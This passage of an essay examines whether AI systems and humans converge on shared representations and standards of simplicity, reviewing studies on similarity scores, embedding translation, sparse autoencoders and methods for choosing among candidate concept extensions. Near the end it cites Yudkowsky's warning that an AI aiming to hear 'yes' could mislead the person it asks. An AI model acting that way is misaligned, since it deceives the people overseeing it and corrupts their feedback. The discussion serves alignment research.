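Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total eclipse leaves much out. When Huh and colleagues varied the length of captions for the same pictures, more detailed captions gave higher scores. This fits the idea that missing information limits convergence. In an extreme case, one system would see only the lamp on the staircase and another only the downstairs switch, and neither could work out what the other saw.

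Colour is a more favourable case for convergence. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs and others from language models trained on text. All of them roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. But they also mention a less interesting reason for convergence, which is that researchers often try to build systems that imitate people and all favour designs that run well on the same hardware.

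### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can also appear more alike because of how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić identified two such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). One comes from a network's width, the number of values it uses for each item. It mainly affects measures that use every pair of items, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which also runs from 0 to 1. If two networks assign unrelated random vectors of length d to n items, the simplest version of CKA gives an average score of about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for vectors of 256 numbers, 0.5 for 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for 8,192. The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance doesn't depend on width.

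The other effect comes from depth. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The highest score from 2,304 comparisons will tend to exceed the highest from 144, even if none of the layers have anything in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

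(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original procedure. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. So the representations of better models match more closely in which items are near each other, but there is little evidence that they match more closely in overall arrangement. They don't match in short distances either. Three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as three items at 0, 1 and 100, although the distances are very different. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, and they found the same pattern when comparing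 language models with video models.

The correction supports the original trend in nearest neighbours, but 0.16 is still not a high score. The main comparison also used three families of language models from 2022 and 2023, which are much weaker than current models.

A high CKA score also can't by itself show that two networks have learned the same thing about the world, because untrained networks can score high too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design and concludes that training made them less alike. It proposes that language models represent their inputs similarly but reason about them differently, much as mammals have similar early visual areas but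 different systems for planning and movement. The measure itself may explain part of the drop after training, because CKA also depends on how many dimensions a network's activity fills, which training can change.

### Translation without paired examples

The best evidence for convergence comes from translating one network's representations into another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a passage of text into a single vector, or embedding, for uses such as search. They gave two such models a million passages each, with no passage in common, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the resulting vectors. The training data included neither the text nor any pair of vectors for the same passage.

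Vec2vec converts vectors from both models into a shared space and from there into either model's format. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network classifies as genuine. The translator is also trained to recover the original vector after converting it to the other model's format and back, or only to the shared space and back. Another training objective is to keep pairs of vectors about as similar as they were before translation.

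Jha and colleagues tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. They translated each passage's vector from one model's format to another's, then checked whether the second model's closest vector belonged to the same passage. Across the twenty directions of translation between five text models, it did 82 to 100 per cent of the time. However, three of the five models were built on BERT, and their vectors matched one another almost perfectly without translation. The real evidence therefore comes from the other fourteen directions, where matching untranslated vectors was no better than guessing, but the closest vector to the translated one was still the right one at least 82 per cent of the time.

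The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia text, but it also worked well on tweets. In twelve of the fourteen harder directions, it found the right match among 800 tweets at least 87 per cent of the time. It did much worse on hospital records, finding the right match between 1 and 60 per cent of the time in those fourteen directions. Between the text models and CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to choose the best of several runs. In one direction, accuracy was 92 per cent with a million passages from one model, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

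These results show that the arrangement of one model's vectors can contain enough information to find their counterparts in another model. A translation map found this way would need no labelled examples, and labelled examples made it hard to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. But the method works only if the arrangement has no misleading symmetry. If all four states of the staircase are equally common, swapping the two states with the upstairs switch up leaves every frequency unchanged, so we can't tell from the frequencies whether a feature means *b* or *d*. Passages of text are evidently arranged more irregularly. Applying the method to people would also require a large collection of vectors for human thoughts, which nobody has.

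### Similar answers from different representations

Two networks that give exactly the same answers must have closely related representations, under certain conditions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. Such a model represents an input x as a vector f(x) and each possible answer y as a vector g(y), and gives y a probability proportional to

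exp(f(x) · g(y)).

If two such models always assign the same probabilities, and their vectors use every available dimension, then a linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, measured by KL divergence, even when no linear transformation comes close to matching their representations.

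Suppose a model arranges the vectors for "car", "truck", "ship" and other answers around a circle, and the vector for a picture of a truck points towards "truck". If the answer vectors are long, "truck" gets almost all the probability and the neighbouring answers share a tiny remainder. A second model can therefore place "truck" between different neighbours and still give nearly the same probabilities, so the KL divergence between the two models is small. In a simulation of this kind, lengthening the answer vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of the representations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match.

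Nielsen and colleagues then trained networks to classify small photographs into ten classes, using only two numbers to represent each photograph. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two performed about equally well (test losses of 1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a similarity of only 0.55. This illustrates the theorem more than it confirms it, because the networks' answers weren't very close (the divergence was about 1.1) and two numbers leave little room for ten classes. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks gave closer answers and had more similar representations, as we would expect if size promotes convergence.

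The theorem shows that the networks can differ in this way, but not that they usually do. Such a difference would matter for unusual cases. The two networks might agree about ordinary trucks, but if an odd truck falls near the edge of its class, the first might classify it as a ship and the second as a horse. The natural-latents theorem has a similar weakness with rare cases.

### Do the same features appear each time?

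Kirchner's proposed test with two sparse autoencoders resembles an experiment that researchers had already run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both autoencoders in a pair were trained on the same language model's activity, with the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if the direction it read from and the direction it wrote to each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

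The autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents when each had about 33,000 and was trained on a small Pythia model, but only 30 per cent when each had 131,000 and was trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others.

Paulo and Belrose had an automated system describe what activated each latent and then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity. Shared latents tended to score higher, but some unshared ones also scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. So a second analysis of the same model might not find a feature that people can understand.

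Agreement was higher for older autoencoders, which limit activity with a penalty, than for newer ones, which keep a fixed number of latents active. It also rose with longer training and fell when latents were added. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a model's activity in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

These results are compatible with the theorems about condensation, because the experiment compared the directions of single latents, while Eisenstat's theorem compares the information in whole groups of them. Two autoencoders might divide the same information at different points, as the two people did when they summarised the random walk, and the experiment would count that as disagreement. But the results show that two descriptions of a single network can differ a great deal. Differences between the features found in two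 networks may therefore come from the autoencoders, and the networks could be more alike than their lists of features suggest.

Similarity scores also don't determine what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the *disjunction problem* from philosophy to the Platonic hypothesis. If a state is active whenever one of two things is present, it might represent the first, the second, or "one or the other". Suppose two systems trained on medical records from before ventilators both have a feature that is active for living patients. A perfect similarity score on those records would not tell us whether each feature represents circulation or brain function, or whether both represent the same thing. The paper suggests that a better version of the hypothesis would need to account for how systems use their representations in tasks.

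*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also haven't agreed on what networks would be converging to. It adds that the similarity between two models depends on the items used to compare them as well as on the models. A similarity score based on Wikipedia pictures may therefore be poor evidence of how alike two networks are on unusual medical cases.

### Comparing networks with people

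Networks could converge with each other without converging with human brains. If the Platonic hypothesis extends to brains, the factors that make networks more alike should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives three predictions from this: models should match brain data better when they are larger, when they are trained on more tasks, and when they are trained on several kinds of input.

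It is doubtful that larger vision networks match people better. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared networks with people's judgements of how similar things are. A network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal objects and sports equipment. They concluded that making networks larger was unlikely to be enough to give them human concepts. In its review of related work, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) likewise reports that data and objective often matter more than size or design, and that vision models rely more on texture and less on shape than people do.

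People and networks may also give different weights to the same properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the dimensions that determine which objects people and networks treat as similar. Some dimensions concern meaning, such as whether something is an animal, and others concern appearance, such as whether it is round. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, people relied more on meaning than networks did, and less on appearance. Many of the networks' dimensions were easy to interpret, but closer comparison showed that they only approximated the human dimensions they seemed to match and were less consistent than their labels suggested.

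A difference in weights can change how a new case is classified, as it did for the patient with circulation but no capacity for consciousness. Looking only at whether a network has the human dimensions would miss this difference.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that vision networks once came to resemble primate vision more closely as they improved at standard tasks. On three benchmarks, this trend has levelled off, and in some cases reversed, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. The researchers suggest that the networks may have learned visual strategies that primates don't use.

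Vision networks could therefore become more like each other while becoming less like us. The two trends come from studies that used different measures and models, so we can't yet compare them directly. But the trend away from human representations weighs against the idea that every accurate observer will arrive at the same best representation. We also have less reason to expect human-like solutions on tasks where networks outperform people, since the networks must be using something that people miss or can't use.

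Other findings give more support to convergence. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in networks with varied designs and objectives, and found some that recur across them. Some of these relate to the meaning of a scene, and others to simple features such as patterns of light and dark. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later stages of human visual processing align with the representations of large language models, even though these models learn from text. As with the similarities between networks, this partial similarity is compatible with large differences elsewhere.

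### Training networks to be more human-like

Because data and objectives matter so much, developers may be able to increase convergence deliberately. Muttenthaler and colleagues used one set of human similarity judgements to learn a linear transformation of a network's representations, and the transformed representations also matched people substantially better on two other sets. Since the transformation only rotates, stretches and shrinks what the network already represents, much of the information behind human judgements must already have been present but weighted wrongly.

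*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of matching human representations at several levels of abstraction. A network's representations can match people's at one level but not at another. For example, a network might group spaniels with terriers, as people do, yet place dogs closer to brown sofas than to fish. A nearest-neighbour score could miss this because it compares only the closest items, and for a spaniel those may all be dogs.

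Training a language model on human behaviour can also bring its internal representations closer to brain activity. In 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, which was trained to match people's behaviour in psychology experiments. One test used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a decision task. Centaur's training data included no brain data and neither of the two stories used to introduce the task. Its representations still predicted the brain activity consistently better than those of Llama, a model that lacked the training on behaviour.

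Both results concern generalisation to new tests of human similarity judgements or behaviour, and they make it plausible that training on some human judgements improves a network's match with others. Neither involved cases like the first ventilator patients, where people had not yet settled how to classify what they saw. Training that changes the weights also relies on human judgements to produce a match that convergence was supposed to produce without them.

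### Will stronger networks become harder to understand?

The reversal in vision resembles an older conjecture that networks become easier to understand as they grow stronger, up to a point, and then become harder to understand. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, attributed this idea to Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks and was then at OpenAI. Hubinger wrote the post after many exchanges with Olah but presented it as his own interpretation, so the conjecture may not be exactly what Olah believed.

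As networks become more capable, their features might become easier for people to understand, and then harder. A weak network may not have the capacity to represent dogs, and so may rely on a jumble of textures that tend to appear with them. A stronger one can represent dogs themselves, which makes its features easier for us to recognise. A network that goes well beyond human ability may use more useful distinctions than ours, and we may have no words for them.

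Linsley and colleagues found that vision networks became more like primates as they improved, until the trend stopped or reversed at around human accuracy. This roughly matches the conjecture, which would place the turn there. But similarity to primates isn't the same as intelligibility, since people can understand some systems that work quite differently from them, and nobody completely understands the human visual system.

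The comparison of language models by Shani and colleagues also fits the downward part of the curve, since BERT matched human categories and typicality judgements better than much larger and newer models. However, the difference may be due to training objective rather than size, because BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while most later models learned to predict the next word. In the study of vision networks, size had almost no effect on how well the networks matched human judgements. That result fits neither a rise nor a fall, although the networks may have covered too narrow a range of sizes to show a curve.

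If strong networks all arrive at similar representations, these could be either human ones or the unfamiliar ones that the conjecture predicts. In the second case, convergence would still make networks easier to understand, because people who had learned one network's concepts would already know many of another's. Grandmasters have learned concepts from AlphaZero, which suggests that the fall in intelligibility could be partly temporary.

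Studies with autoencoders are harder to use as evidence, because researchers often use more latents for larger models. Paulo and Belrose found that adding latents reduced the agreement between autoencoders even when the model stayed the same. If a larger model's features look stranger or less stable, the cause could be either the model or the larger autoencoder.

A direct test would apply the same analysis tool to networks that differ only in size and amount of training. People would see a few examples of what activates a feature and then predict whether new cases, including unusual ones, would activate it. If the conjecture is right, their predictions should improve from the weakest networks to those of intermediate strength, then get worse for the strongest. Giving people more time and more examples would then show whether the strongest networks' features were merely unfamiliar or had no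 pattern that people could learn.

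## Whether convergence would give a shared standard of simplicity

If AI systems came to represent the world as people do, choosing the simplest rule might lead both to the same concepts. An argument that it would has four premises.

1. Capable AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways.
2. They also come to represent it as people do.
3. Learners that share a representation rank rules by simplicity in the same order.
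4. Learners that share an ordering extend a concept to the same new cases.

There is fairly good evidence that AI systems are growing more alike, although the measured overlap is still small. The evidence that they are growing more like people is mixed, because networks share many human categories but vision networks have stopped becoming more human-like as they improve. Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic and think convergence is largely the default, among AI systems and between them and people. Even if they are right, it remains to be shown that a shared representation leads to a shared ordering by simplicity, and that a shared ordering leads to a shared extension.

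### Shared information and shared costs

On the staircase, the person's features (*a* and *b*) and the machine's (*a* and *d*) determine each other, so the two learners can state the same facts. But *b* takes 2 bits for the person to express and 8 for the machine, and *d* the reverse. A simplicity ordering depends on how many bits each rule takes, which can differ between learners who have the same information. The theorem about natural latents has the same limit, since it guarantees that one agent's latent is a function of another's but not that the function is short.

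Wentworth drew a similar distinction in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain all the information about its trees, but picking out the trees would require specifying which arrangements of molecules count as a tree. Many neural networks, by contrast, have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, so "tree" is simpler to specify in the network than in the simulation.

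He attributes the difference to limited capacity. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no predictable difference to anything far away, so a system that can't carry that much detail does better to pass on a summary. People have limited capacity too, which gives us some reason to expect that the same things will be simple for people and networks to represent. But a capacity limit doesn't always single out one summary. For example, the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *d*) each take two bits to store, so the limit doesn't favor either.

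Some measures of similarity would detect the difference between these pairs. If we plot the four states with *a* and *b* as axes, flipping only the upstairs switch moves us to a neighbouring corner of a square. With *a* and *d* as axes, the same flip also changes the lamp and moves us to the opposite corner. So different states are close together in the two representations.

However, a linear match between two representations is not enough to give a shared standard of simplicity. The earlier network has features with amplitudes 10 and 1. A linear map would turn its representation exactly into that of a network with the amplitudes reversed, but the two networks give opposite answers when the features conflict.

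A stricter kind of match would be enough, at least for a network that fits its labels with the smallest possible weights. The answer of such a network to a new case depends only on the labels and on the *inner products* between cases, which we get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. With one labelled case **x**₁, whose label is y₁, the answer to a new case **x** is

f(**x**) = y₁ (**x** · **x**₁) / (**x**₁ · **x**₁).

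If **x**₁ is (10, 1) with label 1 and the new case is (10, −1), the answer is (100 − 1)/101 = 99/101. With the amplitudes reversed, the cases are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the answer is (1 − 100)/101 = −99/101. The formula for many labelled cases is longer but also uses only inner products. So if two networks have the same inner products for all cases, old and new, they will extend any set of labels to new cases in the same way, even if their individual features are quite different. This also holds if one network's inner products are a constant multiple of the other's, because the constant cancels.

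Convergence could therefore give learners of this kind a shared standard of simplicity, but they would have to converge on the whole arrangement of cases. Gröger and colleagues found good evidence only that networks increasingly agree on which items are nearest neighbours, which leaves the distances between items largely undetermined.

People seem to agree to a considerable extent on which rules are simple. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. A handful of examples fits an enormous number of extensions, so children could hardly settle on the usual ones unless they found roughly the same rules simple. Researchers could test AI systems for the same agreement by teaching an invented word to people and to a model with the same few examples, then comparing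 their answers on cases where the likely meanings differ. This would measure agreement about simplicity more directly than a similarity score does.

### When an ordering survives translation

People and an AI can rank two rules in the same order without assigning them the same lengths. Suppose rules h and g both fit the labels, and h is shorter in the human vocabulary. Let L_H be a rule's length in the human vocabulary and L_M its length in the machine's. If restating h in the machine's vocabulary adds at most t bits, and restating g in the human vocabulary adds at most t′ bits, then

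L_M(h) ≤ L_H(h) + t and L_M(g) ≥ L_H(g) − t′.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

L_M(g) − L_M(h) ≥ [L_H(g) − L_H(h)] − (t + t′).

The expression in square brackets is the human gap, the number of bits by which h is shorter for people. If this gap is greater than t + t′, h is also shorter for the machine.

With 10 bits each way, the order stays the same whenever the human gap exceeds 20 bits. A human gap of 30 bits leaves h at least 10 bits shorter for the machine, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 for h. A human gap of 3 bits could become a gap of 17 bits in the other direction, or odds of about 131,000 to 1 for g. The staircase reaches the bound. The human gap between *b* and *d* is 6 bits, and t and t′ are also 6 bits each, so the lowest possible gap for the machine is −6 bits, which is the gap it has.

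The constant in the invariance theorem has to cover every possible rule, while t and t′ concern only h and g, so they can be much smaller, which would make the guarantee more useful. But a learner that weighs all the rules by their probability needs a wider margin, because a thousand rivals that are each 10 bits longer than h together have about as much weight as h.

Choosing the simplest rule is therefore fairly safe for concepts whose rivals are much more complicated. For example, the odd rival to the wish for a high bank balance added an exception about the Bitcoin blockchain. If a word of English takes about 10 bits, a ten-word exception adds about 100 bits. The odd rule could be simpler for an AI only if the AI's vocabulary saved most of those bits, for example because it already had a feature for that exact exception. Even a fairly large difference in vocabulary would usually leave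 the ordinary rule simpler.

Several of the rival definitions of death, however, took one attribute each, so the gap in simplicity between them was zero in human concepts, and any difference in vocabulary could make one simpler than another. People tend to argue about rules that are this closely matched, so the guarantee is least likely to hold in the disputes where it would be most useful.

Convergence would help by making t and t′ smaller. If it reduced their sum from 100 bits to 20, the machine's simplicity ranking could no longer reverse the human one where the human gap is between 20 and 100 bits. But convergence would not break ties, and it could create them. If the person and the machine both had features for *a*, *b* and *d*, then *b* and *d* would each take one literal, so neither would be simpler.

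Researchers don't yet have a way to measure t for a human concept in a real network. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes the case where t is large, in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be long in the AI's "internal language" and developers would need very high precision to instil it.

### From a shared ordering to a shared extension

Two learners can rank their rules in the same order and still classify new cases differently if their features match only on familiar cases. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

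If every patient with a collapsed lung in such a collection had a drain, and no one else did, a doctor's feature for a collapsed lung would match a classifier's feature for a drain perfectly on these pictures. The simplest rule for both would be "the label applies when this feature is active", and their labels would differ only for a patient with an untreated collapsed lung.

If the human concept is not the simplest rule in human terms, an AI that shared every human feature, on new cases as well as old, could still learn the wrong concept by choosing the simplest rule. For example, the American legal standard for death joins two conditions with an "or", but the records from before ventilators also fit shorter rules that use a single attribute. Two learners with the same vocabulary who both chose the simplest rule that fits those records might agree perfectly with each other and still both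 get American law wrong.

### Whether convergence would extend to human values

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people might not use the simplest boundary, because what they care about can affect where they draw it. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with hospital care. We call only the second poison fatal. Both destroy organs, and we could predict their effects equally well if we drew the line elsewhere. We draw it where we do because we care much more about the brain than about one kidney.

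According to a summary of this argument that MinibearRex reposted in *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*, the boundary of the category "alive" also depends on what we value, which is why new technology creates new moral dilemmas and why morality is hard to teach to a computer. An AI could share all the concepts we use to predict the world and still have no reason of its own to draw the boundary of "alive" where we do.

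In a reply to Wentworth's 2024 post, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI's ontology would probably resemble ours in some respects, and he would not be surprised if it included distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less resemblance in concepts about possible actions, and much less in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something easy to understand when it takes them little effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky regards both human values and *corrigibility* (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

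Wentworth's case for expecting more convergence starts with trees. Evolution produced trees through a long series of accidents, and their inner workings are a mess, but networks still learn a simple feature for them. He argues that this is because a short summary captures what we can learn about other trees from one tree. A short summary of human beings should be useful for the same reason, and he expects it to include their values, much as a summary of a tree includes its branching pattern. In 2020 he put the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would have a simple embedding of human values at about 70 per cent. In 2024 he put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about alien ontologies at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

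A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives another argument for convergence. Knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting the mistakes students will make. Similarly, an AI that predicts what people say about their values may do better if it has a clear idea of what they are trying to express.

Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use a concept like "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do, but thought it might still need that concept to predict people. He also narrowed his claim about values to the view that people value things they describe with natural abstractions, and he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural.

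An AI might need only a good model of people to extend human concepts to new cases. If it had a simple feature for "what people would count as alive", it could use that feature even if it had no such category of its own. An AI that learns from human writing seems more likely to have such a feature than one that learned only from physics. But the networks that Wentworth cites learned features for trees and similar objects, so they support his argument better for ordinary objects than for values.

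Training would also have to select the feature for human values over the alternatives. One alternative, much like the human simulator, is a model of the labelling process, errors included. Wentworth describes a window in which the labels are good enough to point towards values but too noisy for the AI to learn how people produced them. Suppose a rule about the labelling process is 100 bits longer than a rule about values but predicts each label better by 0.01 bits on average. If we add each rule's length to its prediction error, the rule about values has the lower total until the AI has seen 10,000 labels, and the rule about the process has the lower total after that.

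Wentworth says this window may not exist. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that training would lead to an AI that pursues human values, if the AI has a simple embedding of them. He put the chance of the whole sequence of events at about 10 per cent.

### Accepting only what is simplest for both

As long as the two orderings may differ, one cautious policy is to accept an extension only when it is simplest in both vocabularies. On the staircase, the person chooses *b* and the machine chooses *d*, so the policy accepts neither. The machine could still act when the two rules give the same answer, but they do so only when the upstairs switch is down, as it was in every labelled case. The policy therefore prevents the machine from acting on *d* by mistake, but leaves it with no answer when that switch is up.

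The policy does better for concepts where one rule is clearly simplest. If the simplest rule in the human vocabulary is simpler than each of its rivals by more than t + t′, the two vocabularies are certain to agree on it. The policy therefore sensibly accepts the ordinary meaning of a high bank balance and leaves the question of ventilated patients open.

However, agreement doesn't show that a rule is correct. A network may separate wolves on snow from foxes on grass by colour, and a person who had never seen either animal might do the same. If a one-attribute rule for death came first in both vocabularies, the policy would accept it even though it conflicts with the law. The policy protects us when human and machine ideas of simplicity differ, but not when the correct concept departs from both.

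It is also hard to apply, because no one can confidently list the primitive features of a large network or a human mind. Developers could estimate the two orderings indirectly, by training several networks and several groups of people on the same examples and seeing which extensions they learn. But the developers would have to know in advance which new cases are worth testing.

A more permissive policy would combine a concept's description lengths in many vocabularies. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes counting a concept as more natural if the most efficient representations of our universe, taken together, embed it more simply. The staircase has three possible pairs of primitive features: *a* and *b*, *a* and *d*, and *b* and *d*. In two of them *b* takes 2 bits, and in the third it takes 8, for an average of 4. The average for *d* is also 4. The two rules therefore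 tie if the three vocabularies have equal weight, and the choice of weights determines which rule ranks as simpler. For a human concept, there is a good case for giving the human vocabulary most of the weight, but then the other vocabularies contribute little.

### Asking a person to choose

Another approach is to have the AI produce several extensions and ask a person which one is right. Armstrong divides concept extrapolation into generating candidates and choosing among them. Lee and colleagues built a system that works this way, called DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"). They explain it with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which one classifier could sort by animal and another by background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which way of sorting was intended.

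DivDis trains one network with several outputs, each representing a different rule. All the outputs must fit the labelled pictures. Training also uses unlabelled pictures of the new kind and pushes the outputs towards statistical independence on them, so that knowing one output's answer doesn't help predict another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over simple disagreement because an output could disagree with another by reversing every answer while still relying on the same features. They then label a few of the pictures on which the outputs differ most and keep the output that gets the most right.

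This works well for the staircase. If all four positions of the switches are equally common among the unlabelled cases, *b* and *d* are the only independent pair among the four rules that fit the labels. A system with two outputs would therefore tend to find these two. It could then ask a person about the case with both switches up, and the answer would rule out one of them.

DivDis also worked well in the team's experiments. In one, every waterbird in the labelled pictures appeared over water and every landbird over land. The researchers scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent with two outputs, while an ordinary pair of separately trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. When the researchers varied the number of labels from the new setting, DivDis did better with 4 labels than two other methods did with 128.

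The candidate rules still depend on what is simple for the network, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found when they studied DivDis and a related method in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. Even assuming that someone would always choose the best rule on offer, switching from the best to the second-best type of network or initial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. In another experiment, two types of network had the same labelled pictures. With one set of unlabelled pictures, the first type scored 89 per cent and the second 57 per cent. With another set, the first scored 55 per cent and the second 77 per cent.

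Generating more candidates did not solve this. With the second-best network on the bird pictures, DivDis scored 49.4 per cent with two rules and 48.4 per cent with five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity by itself guarantees very little. For example, with four new yes-or-no cases, there can be seven rules, any two of which disagree on at least half the cases, while none gets more than two right. The person then can't choose the intended rule, because it isn't among the candidates.

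A shared standard of simplicity would also help here by moving the intended rule closer to the top of the AI's list. If that rule takes 20 bits in the AI's vocabulary, more than a million shorter strings could come before it. If convergence reduced it to 10 bits, at most 1,023 could. The existing labels would eliminate many of these rules. Even with a million candidates left, a person could find the right one by answering about 20 questions, if each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates. The person's time is therefore less of an obstacle than getting the right rule onto the list.

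The person also has to know the answers. Anyone can label a picture of a cow in the desert, but the cases that best separate two rules are often unlike anything people have seen, as the first ventilated patients were. Armstrong gives "liberty" as a concept that may have no clearly correct extrapolation. Someone who extends such a concept to a new case is deciding what it covers, and another person might reasonably decide differently, as different countries have in defining death.

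Some questions are hard for an AI to ask people. An image classifier can show people the picture it is unsure about, but an AI that is unsure about a plan has to describe the plan's consequences in human terms. That requires a good translation, and the description may leave out the fact that would have changed the person's mind. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest looking at the rules themselves. In one of their experiments, a display showed which parts of an image each output relied on. One used a handwritten digit and the other a vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose between them without labelling any new case. This works only when people can recognise the features on display, so it would not help with patterns they can't see.

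Yudkowsky also warned in 2008 against making a person's answer the AI's goal. An AI whose goal was to hear "yes" could achieve it by misleading the person or by changing what counts as asking. The AI should instead treat the person's answers as evidence about the concept, which requires it to have already learned what it means to ask someone a fair question.

Armstrong suggests that when nobody can answer, an AI could pursue a cautious mixture of the candidate goals. If the labels fit both making people happy and making videos of happy people, it could maximise log R₁ + log R₂, where R₁ and R₂ measure success at each. If success at each goal is proportional to the amount spent on it from a fixed budget, the sum is greatest when the AI spends half on each. It would waste half its budget on videos, but the logarithm would stop it from neglecting people entirely. This too works only if making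 people happy is one of the candidates.
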